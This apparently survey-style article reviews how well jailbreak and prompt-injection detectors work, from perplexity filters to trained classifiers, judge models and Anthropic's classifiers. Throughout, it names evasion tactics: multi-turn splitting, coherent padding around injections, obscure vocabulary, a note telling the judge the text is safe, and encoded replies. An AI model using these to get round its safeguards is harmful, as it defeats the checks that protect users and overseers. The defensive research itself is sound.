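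The researchers used thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 but never define them. They can't be raw perplexities, because almost any prompt scores above 2. They are probably multiples of a baseline for ordinary text, since the researchers say the detector looks for "above-baseline perplexity". With a baseline of 20, for example, the thresholds would be perplexities of 40 to 200.

The 3,000 records provide much less evidence than their number suggests. A prompt that passes at the lowest threshold also passes at all the others, and a separate scoring model gives a prompt the same perplexity whichever chatbot receives it. If the researchers used one scoring model throughout, the result amounts to 0 detections in 100 prompts. If those prompts were a random sample of fluent jailbreaks, the true detection rate could be as high as about 3%, which is far too low to be useful.

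Surprisingly, the detector never fired at twice the baseline. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens, or 40 separate ten-token windows. If 5% of the windows in ordinary prose reached twice the baseline, and windows were independent, a prompt of that length would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. A working detector should then have flagged most of these prompts by chance. Perhaps the baseline was unusually high or the detector was faulty. The researchers publish no perplexity values that would settle the question.

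They also tested no harmless prompts, so the audit provides no false-positive rate. They conclude that the attacks score at or below the normal range, and that no threshold could catch them without discarding most innocent traffic. This may be true, but their data can't confirm it. Part of the result also follows from their definition, because a prompt with unusual perplexity wouldn't count as semantic.

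### Changes that the detector didn't cause

A separate rule, which Pratap and colleagues call a token-ratio heuristic, filtered 803 records (27%), but they don't explain what ratio it measured. If the rule had depended only on the prompt, it would have given the same verdict for all six models and all five thresholds, and the total would be a multiple of 30. Because 803 is a multiple of neither five nor six, the verdicts must have varied with both the model and the threshold if the records are complete. The rule may have used each model's own tokenizer. Without tests on harmless prompts, we can't tell whether filtering 27% of attacks was a success, because the rule might have filtered as large a share of harmless prompts.

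Average attack success was 13.3% without a defence and 11.5% with the filter. The table shows the results for each model.

| Model | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |

The perplexity detector never fired, so it can't have caused any of these changes. No filter could have caused the increases for Gemma and DeepSeek, because blocking prompts doesn't make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. More likely, the chatbots answered the same prompts differently on different runs, or the automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, mislabeled some answers. The drop for Phi-4 looks too large for random variation alone. The token-ratio rule may explain some of it, but the researchers don't say how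 many of the 803 filtered records came from that model.

Granite and Phi-4 account for 315 of the 346 successes. Many of these are probably the same prompts working again at another threshold, since a model that answers a prompt once will often answer it again.

The attackers in this audit did not adapt. They didn't know a detector existed, and most of their prompts were already public. Tests on old attacks usually make a defence look better than it is, so a detector that fails such a test is unlikely to catch attackers who try to evade it. The result agrees with the earlier finding that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught 0 of 23 hand-written jailbreaks.

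The corpus is too small and selective to show how common such prompts are in real traffic. It has only 100 prompts across six families of attack, and the researchers chose them to represent fluent attacks. Four of the six models refused all 100 even with no defence in place, so many of the prompts may be outdated.

### Requests spread over several messages

A fluent attack can also split a request across several harmless-looking messages. Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 four-turn conversations of this kind, and 2,526 (42%) ended in a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all single-message attacks with no defence in place, but the four-turn attacks succeeded against it 76% of the time.

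The researchers tested these attacks against a monitor that scored every turn for harmfulness and added up the evidence. It flagged only 306 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks (12%). It also flagged 15% of the other conversations, though these seem to have been failed attacks rather than innocent chats.

Adding up the scores of several prompts can expose a persistent attacker, but only if those scores are distributed at least slightly differently from the scores of ordinary prompts. The monitor scored each turn with keywords or a language model. Perplexity would probably have done no better, because it doesn't measure whether a prompt contains the suspicious words on a keyword list.

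### Comparisons with innocent prompts

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison with innocent prompts that the audit lacks. The team attacked six open chatbots with 28 hand-written jailbreak methods and several automated ones, and took innocent prompts from three public datasets.

Perplexity did no better than guessing (AUROC of 49% to 53%) on hand-written jailbreaks that set the model's instructions against its safety training. Its AUROC was about 68% on hand-written jailbreaks that use inputs that safety training covers poorly, such as Base64, and 70% to 82% on AutoDAN's evolved templates. Even 82% is weak for a filter that is allowed to flag only 1% of innocent prompts.

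The researchers' own detector uses the chatbot's reply instead of the prompt's wording. It adds a short instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder to be a good assistant, and measures how confident the chatbot is about the first token of its reply. Jailbreaks tend to lower that confidence. On the hand-written attacks that perplexity couldn't separate from innocent prompts, this detector had an AUROC of 80% to 97%, and it added almost no computing time.

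The detector failed against an adaptive attacker, though. When Chen and colleagues optimised a suffix against both Vicuna 7B and the detector, with full access to both, the AUROC fell to 48%. Suffixes optimised on other chatbots and then tried on Vicuna were still easy to detect, with an AUROC of 89% to 90%.

### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

Shi and colleagues compared readable and unreadable attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. Because these were indirect attacks, the filter scored the text Gemini retrieved rather than the user's prompt. This makes detection easier than in a chatbot, where the attack and any harmless padding arrive together in one prompt.

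The researchers generated the malicious texts with three methods. Beam Search tries random tokens and keeps those that make the attack more likely to succeed, which produces gibberish. Actor-Critic and TAP use a language model to write and revise the text, so it stays readable. For the detection tests on Gemini 1.5, they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless emails. They later measured attack success on Gemini 2.0 with a filter set to the same false-positive rate.

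| Attack | Flagged, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Flagged, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Success on Gemini 2.0, no filter | Success with filter, attack not adapted | Success with filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 75% | 69% | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor-Critic (readable) | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP (readable) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The filter caught none of the readable attacks on Gemini 1.5. The researchers write that it works "extremely well" against Beam Search, but it missed between a quarter and a third of those texts. Twenty-token windows improved performance, catching 81% with no false positives and 90.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. The samples were probably very small, since 68.75%, the unrounded figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro, is 11 out of 16 and 90.5% is 19 out of 21.

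On Gemini 2.0, the filter hardly reduced the success of Beam Search, the attack it was supposed to stop. Shi and colleagues report the success rate of the best text each attack produced, so a filter can catch three-quarters of the texts and barely change that rate. An attacker needs only one text that gets past the filter and works, since the same text can be sent to many people.

Adapting to the filter made Beam Search and TAP less successful. The researchers suspect that the filter gave the search misleading feedback without making the system much safer. An attacker can use whichever text works best, so the unadapted results of 97.8% and 99.8% better measure the remaining risk. Actor-Critic was the only attack whose best result fell substantially, from 96.8% to 75.0%. The filter may have blocked its strongest texts, or the new searches may have found weaker ones.

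Shi and colleagues warn that a single threshold or window size may not suit every topic, but they didn't measure how often the filter flags harmless code, web addresses or mathematics. Their harmless test set consisted of emails, so the 1% rate may not hold for a service whose users paste in code.

### Low perplexity as a warning sign

Fluent attacks might still be detectable because they are *too* predictable. A language model asked to write an attack tends to produce likely words, and a ready-made template may be repetitive. Kim and colleagues' padded suffixes were too predictable in this way.

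The best evidence that low perplexity can flag jailbreaks comes from a cipher jailbreak that Chen and colleagues tested, which surrounds the enciphered request with fixed instructions and worked examples. Perplexity had an AUROC between 0.7% and 2.7% on these prompts, so they almost always scored lower than innocent ones. A filter that flagged low values instead of high ones would have had an AUROC of at least 97%. But these prompts all follow the same format, so the filter might only be recognising one template. An attacker could change the template, and a simple search for its wording would catch unmodified copies just as well.

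*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies documents that an attacker plants in a collection to degrade the answers of an AI system that searches it. In a collection of financial texts, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for genuine ones. A filter that flagged high perplexity had an AUROC of 19.7%, so one that flagged low perplexity would have reached 80.3%.

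However, the false-positive rate would have been far too high. A threshold set at the perplexity of a typical planted document would flag about a fifth of the genuine documents and miss about half of the planted ones. According to the paper, such a filter would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages.

In a collection of general-knowledge passages, perplexity barely separated planted documents from genuine ones, with an AUROC of 54.8%. The planted documents clustered around a perplexity of 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1, while the genuine ones had a mean of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1. A filter that flagged the narrow range containing the planted documents would also flag many genuine passages.

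Attackers can also avoid a lower limit on perplexity more easily than an upper one. Making a gibberish suffix more predictable while keeping it effective can take a long search, but making fluent text less predictable takes only a few unusual words. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (Huang, Tang et al., 2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests in obscure vocabulary. The rewritten prompts had higher average perplexity than harmless queries, but the two ranges overlapped, so a filter that caught them would also have blocked innocent users. An attacker facing both limits can aim for the wide range between them, where most ordinary prompts lie.

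### Length, machine-written style and self-reference

The poor results of NVIDIA's check, which divides length by perplexity, showed that length adds little to these signals. The prompts in Pratap and colleagues' audit were also short compared with the documents and code that people paste into some services.

Detectors of machine-written text look for subtler patterns than low perplexity, and some work well at a low false-positive rate. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) compares two of them on five tests, none involving jailbreaks, at a threshold that flags 1% of human-written text. Its own detector, EchoPrompt, caught an average of 81.9% of machine-written texts, and a competing detector, IRM, caught 73.1%.

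Such a detector flags machine-written prompts, whether or not they are jailbreaks. Innocent users also have chatbots draft their prompts, or paste in machine-written emails and reports for editing. If, for example, 20% of innocent prompts consist mainly of machine-written text, and EchoPrompt performs as well on prompts as it did in those tests, it would flag about 17% of all innocent prompts (0.20 × 81.9% + 0.80 × 1%). It would also miss nearly all the jailbreaks that people write themselves, including many of those shared on forums.

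Jailbreaks may also have a characteristic vocabulary. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) examined the keywords that distinguish jailbreaks from genuine prompts. They suggest that "explicit reflexivity", where a prompt refers to itself or to the conversation, could be a sign of an attack. Many role-play jailbreaks tell the model what it is and which rules it should follow. But developers write similar instructions for their applications, and NVIDIA found that such prompts caused many of the false positives from its length check. An attacker could also replace the suspicious words or dilute them with good words, as spammers did.

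## Trained detectors that also lean on surface features

Developers can train a classifier on prompts that people have labelled as attacks or benign, instead of choosing a surface statistic by hand. Most such classifiers are language models, so they can respond to a prompt's meaning as well as its surface features. They detect fluent jailbreaks much better than perplexity does, but they also learn to associate attacks with wording and formatting that merely accompany them in the training data.

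### Shortcuts in the training data

During training, a classifier improves by using any pattern that predicts the labels. Suppose all the attacks in its training data are role-plays copied from a forum and all the innocent prompts are office emails. The classifier could label every example correctly by checking for a subject line. It would then let through an attack written as an email, and it might flag an innocent role-play. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Ordinary tests don't reveal it, because the test prompts come from the same forum and mailboxes.

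Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the problem on 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks, from 18 public datasets. Merging two similar datasets left 17, of which six contained only attacks and five contained only benign prompts. For those eleven, a classifier could get the label right just by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin's detector uses logistic regression, like the maximum entropy spam filter, but its features are the internal values of a language model as it processes the prompt.

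When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a detector built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 99.6%. Fomin then trained it on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The AUROC fell to 91.2%. For detectors built on three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The error rates on individual datasets changed far more. The detector flagged 0.8% of Enron's office emails when other Enron emails were in its training data, and 17.4% when they weren't. With Enron removed, most of the emails left in the training data carried attacks, so the detector had probably learned to treat an email as a warning sign. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6% when Mosscap was left out of training. Every Mosscap prompt begins with the same instructions about a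 secret password, and a detector can learn to recognise those instructions instead of the attack itself. Fomin used different samples for the two kinds of test, so these comparisons are approximate.

To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin split the model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret and calculated each one's *retention*:

retention = lowest weight with one dataset left out / weight with all datasets

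A feature's retention is the share of its weight that remains when one dataset is left out. One feature in the study retained about 3%, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights retained less than 50%. However, removing those 14 lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated for them, and Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, didn't close the gap either.

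### Detectors that fail in opposite ways

Fomin also ran several ready-made detectors on the same prompts. ProtectAI and Deepset are text classifiers trained to recognise prompt injections. Meta developed Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard. The table also includes Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to act as a judge, and Fomin's own detector, tested on datasets left out of its training.

| Detector | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Innocent prompts flagged |
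|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's detector | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Deepset | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |

Deepset flags almost every prompt, including harmless ones, so it catches almost every attack. ProtectAI flags few harmless prompts and catches nearly three-quarters of the jailbreaks, but it misses every plain harmful request and most indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or email that the model reads. Missing the plain requests is a minor fault because ProtectAI was built to detect injections.

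No detector in the table catches 90% of jailbreaks while flagging 10% or fewer of the innocent prompts, even though none of the attackers was trying to evade detection. Still, Prompt Guard 2 catches almost half of the jailbreaks while flagging 0.4% of the innocent prompts. In Chen and colleagues' test, perplexity did no better than guessing on many hand-written jailbreaks.

The judge's detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93% across four wordings of its instructions. With the wording that gave the 93% rate, it also flagged 18.9% of innocent prompts.

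### An experiment on wording and context

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested more directly what trained detectors respond to. He wrote some injected instructions that sounded harmful and others that sounded harmless, such as an order to translate the reply. He presented each instruction both on its own and inside an ordinary document. A detector that recognised injections should score an instruction higher when it is hidden in a document, because that placement is what makes it an injection. The table shows the average scores, from 0 (innocent) to 1 (attack).

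| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

The larger Prompt Guard responded mainly to harmful wording. ProtectAI's score for harmlessly worded instructions fell by a factor of more than seven when they were placed inside a document. Length didn't cause the drop, since ProtectAI's average score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around the instruction and 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding. The effect resembles the good word attack on spam filters, which adds innocent words to a spam message, except that here the added text has to make sense.

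An average score of 0.070 doesn't mean that every injection passed, because ProtectAI's threshold in the study was only 0.028. In Biswas's main test, ProtectAI missed 69% of injections that redirected the model without using harmful content. It flagged 40% of the innocent documents, a higher rate than for these attacks. The injections it missed weren't noticeably weaker. On one open chatbot, 38% of them worked, compared with 46% of those it caught, a difference small enough to be chance.

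The same detectors did far better on ordinary jailbreaks. ProtectAI caught 86% and flagged 1.3% of the innocent prompts in the same collection, which is close to what a blocking filter needs. The larger Prompt Guard caught 99% but flagged 16.6% of the innocent prompts. Biswas notes that these jailbreaks resemble the detectors' training data, and Fomin's lower figures for both detectors suggest that results depend heavily on the collection.

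### Harmless prompts about security

Relying on learned wording also causes false alarms. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested the detectors on harmless prompts containing words common in injections. ProtectAI flagged 46% of these, and the two versions of Prompt Guard flagged 19% and 13%.

Shire and Kim's strongest detector had an F1 score, which weighs detection rate and precision equally, of 98.8% on prompts similar to its training data, and it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections, all on subjects such as security, system prompts or model behaviour. No threshold brought that rate below 10% while keeping the F1 score above 95%.

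In a simpler word-counting detector, the strongest signs of an attack, apart from very common words, included "disregard", "hidden" and "instructions". This detector gave an attack score of 0.85 to a user's request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks.

Sentence structure mattered too. The strongest detector flagged 59% of the harmless prompts that used phrases such as "act as" or "imagine you are", compared with 25% of the others. Format had a larger effect. When harmless security-related prompts were wrapped in a data format, surrounded with other text or given a system-style heading, the detector flagged 81% of them.

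More training data helped only with prompts of the same kind. Shire and Kim retrained the detector with 419 harmless security-related prompts that they had written or selected. The false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on a test set of similar prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections. They didn't try retraining on harmless prompts from those collections, which might have worked better.

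These rates come from prompts chosen to be difficult, so they don't predict how often a detector would flag ordinary traffic. They matter most for services whose users write about security or build applications on language models.

### Adaptive attacks on trained detectors

Fomin, Biswas, and Shire and Kim all used fixed sets of attacks. Biswas also ran an adaptive test in which a language model, without access to the detectors' internal workings, rewrote injections as innocent-sounding prose. The detectors missed nearly all of the rewritten injections, some of which still worked on the target models.

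Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested four detectors against attackers with full access. The detectors read the protected model's internal activity, and the researchers set each to flag about 5% of ordinary innocent prompts. They then adapted GCG to lower the detector's score while searching for a suffix that worked. The detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the adapted attacks on Llama 2 7B and none on Vicuna 7B. The attacks still succeeded against the models between 57% and 92% of the time.

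These detectors were easier to evade than a strict perplexity filter was in 2023, when GCG lost most of its effect once Jain and colleagues made it keep perplexity low. One likely reason is that far more strings can give a normal value on a detector's internal measurement than can read naturally. The attackers in this test had no reason to keep their suffixes readable, so a windowed perplexity filter might have caught many of those suffixes.

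Zhang and colleagues also tested seven detectors, at about the same 5% setting, on harmless prompts that sound malicious, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. False-positive rates ranged from 3% to 55%. Four detectors flagged these prompts more than twice as often as ordinary ones, one flagged them slightly more often, and two less often. SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to judge the prompt, had the highest false-positive rate and also the highest detection rate, 99%.

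Their own detector, MTK, compares each prompt with 800 innocent and 800 malicious reference prompts. At every layer of the model, it ranks the reference prompts by how closely their internal activity matches the new prompt's, and records how high the nearest innocent ones rank. An innocent prompt usually stays close to innocent reference prompts across the layers, while a jailbreak tends to start near the malicious ones and move away. MTK flags prompts with unusual sequences of ranks. In the main comparison, it caught 76% of adapted attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, with false-positive rates of 5% and 4%. It flagged 2% of the harmless prompts that sound malicious.

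Those results are much better than the other detectors', but there are several reasons to doubt that they would last:

- Only MTK's developers have attacked it, and only on two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.
- Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't calculate directly how a small change would affect them. The researchers optimised a substitute instead, and a better substitute might work better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is about image defences that looked robust for this kind of reason.
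- A quarter of the innocent reference prompts came from the same collection as the malicious-sounding test prompts. Some of the malicious ones came from AdvBench, which also supplied the requests behind the jailbreaks. Fomin's results show how much that kind of overlap can flatter a detector.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% of the attacks on Llama 2 both worked and escaped detection. They multiply the 72% that worked by the 24% that escaped, which assumes that the two are independent. If every attack that escaped also worked, the figure would be 24%.

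Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat many kinds of defence. They argue that a defence can't count as robust if even one adaptive attack defeats it.

### Filters on both the prompt and the answer

A commercial service can check both the prompt and the answer, which gives it a second chance to stop an attack. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters this way and concluded that at least one of them could detect nearly every jailbreak technique they tried. They also measured how often each filter flagged 417 plain harmful requests and 417 harmless requests on the same topics. The last column below gives the range of detection rates for prompts from eight attacks on GPT-4-Turbo, before the answer was checked.

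| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Jailbreak prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 1–100% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 39–100% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 97–100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 24–100% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 0–97% |
| OpenAI's o3 as judge | 99% | 14% | 93–100% |

One of the six filters, the original Prompt Guard, flags every harmless request, so being caught by "at least one" filter is little evidence that a prompt is an attack. Prompt Guard labels each prompt as benign, an injection or a jailbreak. The researchers may have counted both the injection and jailbreak labels as detections, even for ordinary user requests.

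The conclusion still holds fairly well without Prompt Guard, because o3 caught at least 93% of the prompts from each of the eight attacks. After it also checked the answers, at most 6% from any attack got through. Its 14% false-positive rate comes from requests on sensitive topics, such as the history of bomb technology, and would presumably be lower in ordinary traffic. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per exchange, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

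Some of the paper's other figures contradict each other. For one attack on GPT-4o, Prompt Guard reportedly caught 99% of the prompts, yet 29% passed both checks. The figures for o3 on the two GPT-4 models don't have this problem.

The researchers also ran published attacks as released, most of which were designed without a filter in mind, so the results don't show how well a good filter would do against attackers who prepared for it.

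### Anthropic's classifiers

Stronger evidence for trained detectors comes from tests in which people tried to get past a complete system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a final two-stage system whose second stage is a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 200,000 queries, a total implied by the reported rate of 0.005 per thousand. None found a *universal* jailbreak, defined as one that gets answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

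Even if every refusal in production traffic were a mistake, the system's false-positive rate would be 0.05%, about 1/150 the rate of NVIDIA's length check.

Anthropic later put classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only for particular tasks. In a separate test, an automated attacker sought help with cyberattacks over as many as 400 turns and could back up and retry whenever the system blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Because the attacker learned from each refusal, this test is much harder than a fixed list of old prompts. Anthropic says most of the tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

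This protection came with more false refusals. Anthropic says it can widen a classifier's "safety margin" to block requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones, and that it gave Fable 5 a wider margin than earlier models. Two months after the release, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that made biology questions about 85% less likely to send users to a less capable model. The affected questions had included everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic says the safeguards on the later Fable 5.1 cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

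All these figures come from Anthropic, and they measure the model's training and its classifiers together, so they don't give a detection rate for the classifiers alone. The testers could also only send queries, without access to the classifiers' parameters, and detectors based on surface statistics can't rely on that kind of secrecy.

### What reading meaning and answers adds

An attacker can bring a prompt's perplexity and length into the normal range while keeping the whole harmful request. A detector that classifies prompts by meaning is harder to evade, because the attacker has to hide the request from the detector while leaving it clear enough for the model to answer.

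Attacks are even harder to hide when a detector checks the model's answer, which no statistic computed from the prompt can take into account. CodeChameleon, one of the attacks that Xin and colleagues tested, disguises a request as a programming task containing encrypted text. When it was used on GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 1% of the prompts and 53% of the answers. About 54% of the attacks worked, so the service may have caught most of the harmful answers.

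A judge model that can interpret instructions can also detect an attack whose wording is harmless. Biswas found that Qwen2.5 7B, used as a judge, had an AUROC of 91% on injections that redirect a model without harmful content, compared with 42% for ProtectAI and 63% for the larger Prompt Guard. But the judge's threshold, which he had set using ordinary prompts, was badly placed, and it missed 80% of these injections.

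A judge that understands instructions can be misled by instructions in the prompt it is checking. When Biswas added a note telling the judge that the text was safe, the judge missed 81% of attacks, up from 71%. The same note made the two trained classifiers miss far fewer attacks, presumably because it looked like an injection. An attacker can also try to evade the check on the model's answers by asking the model to encode its reply.
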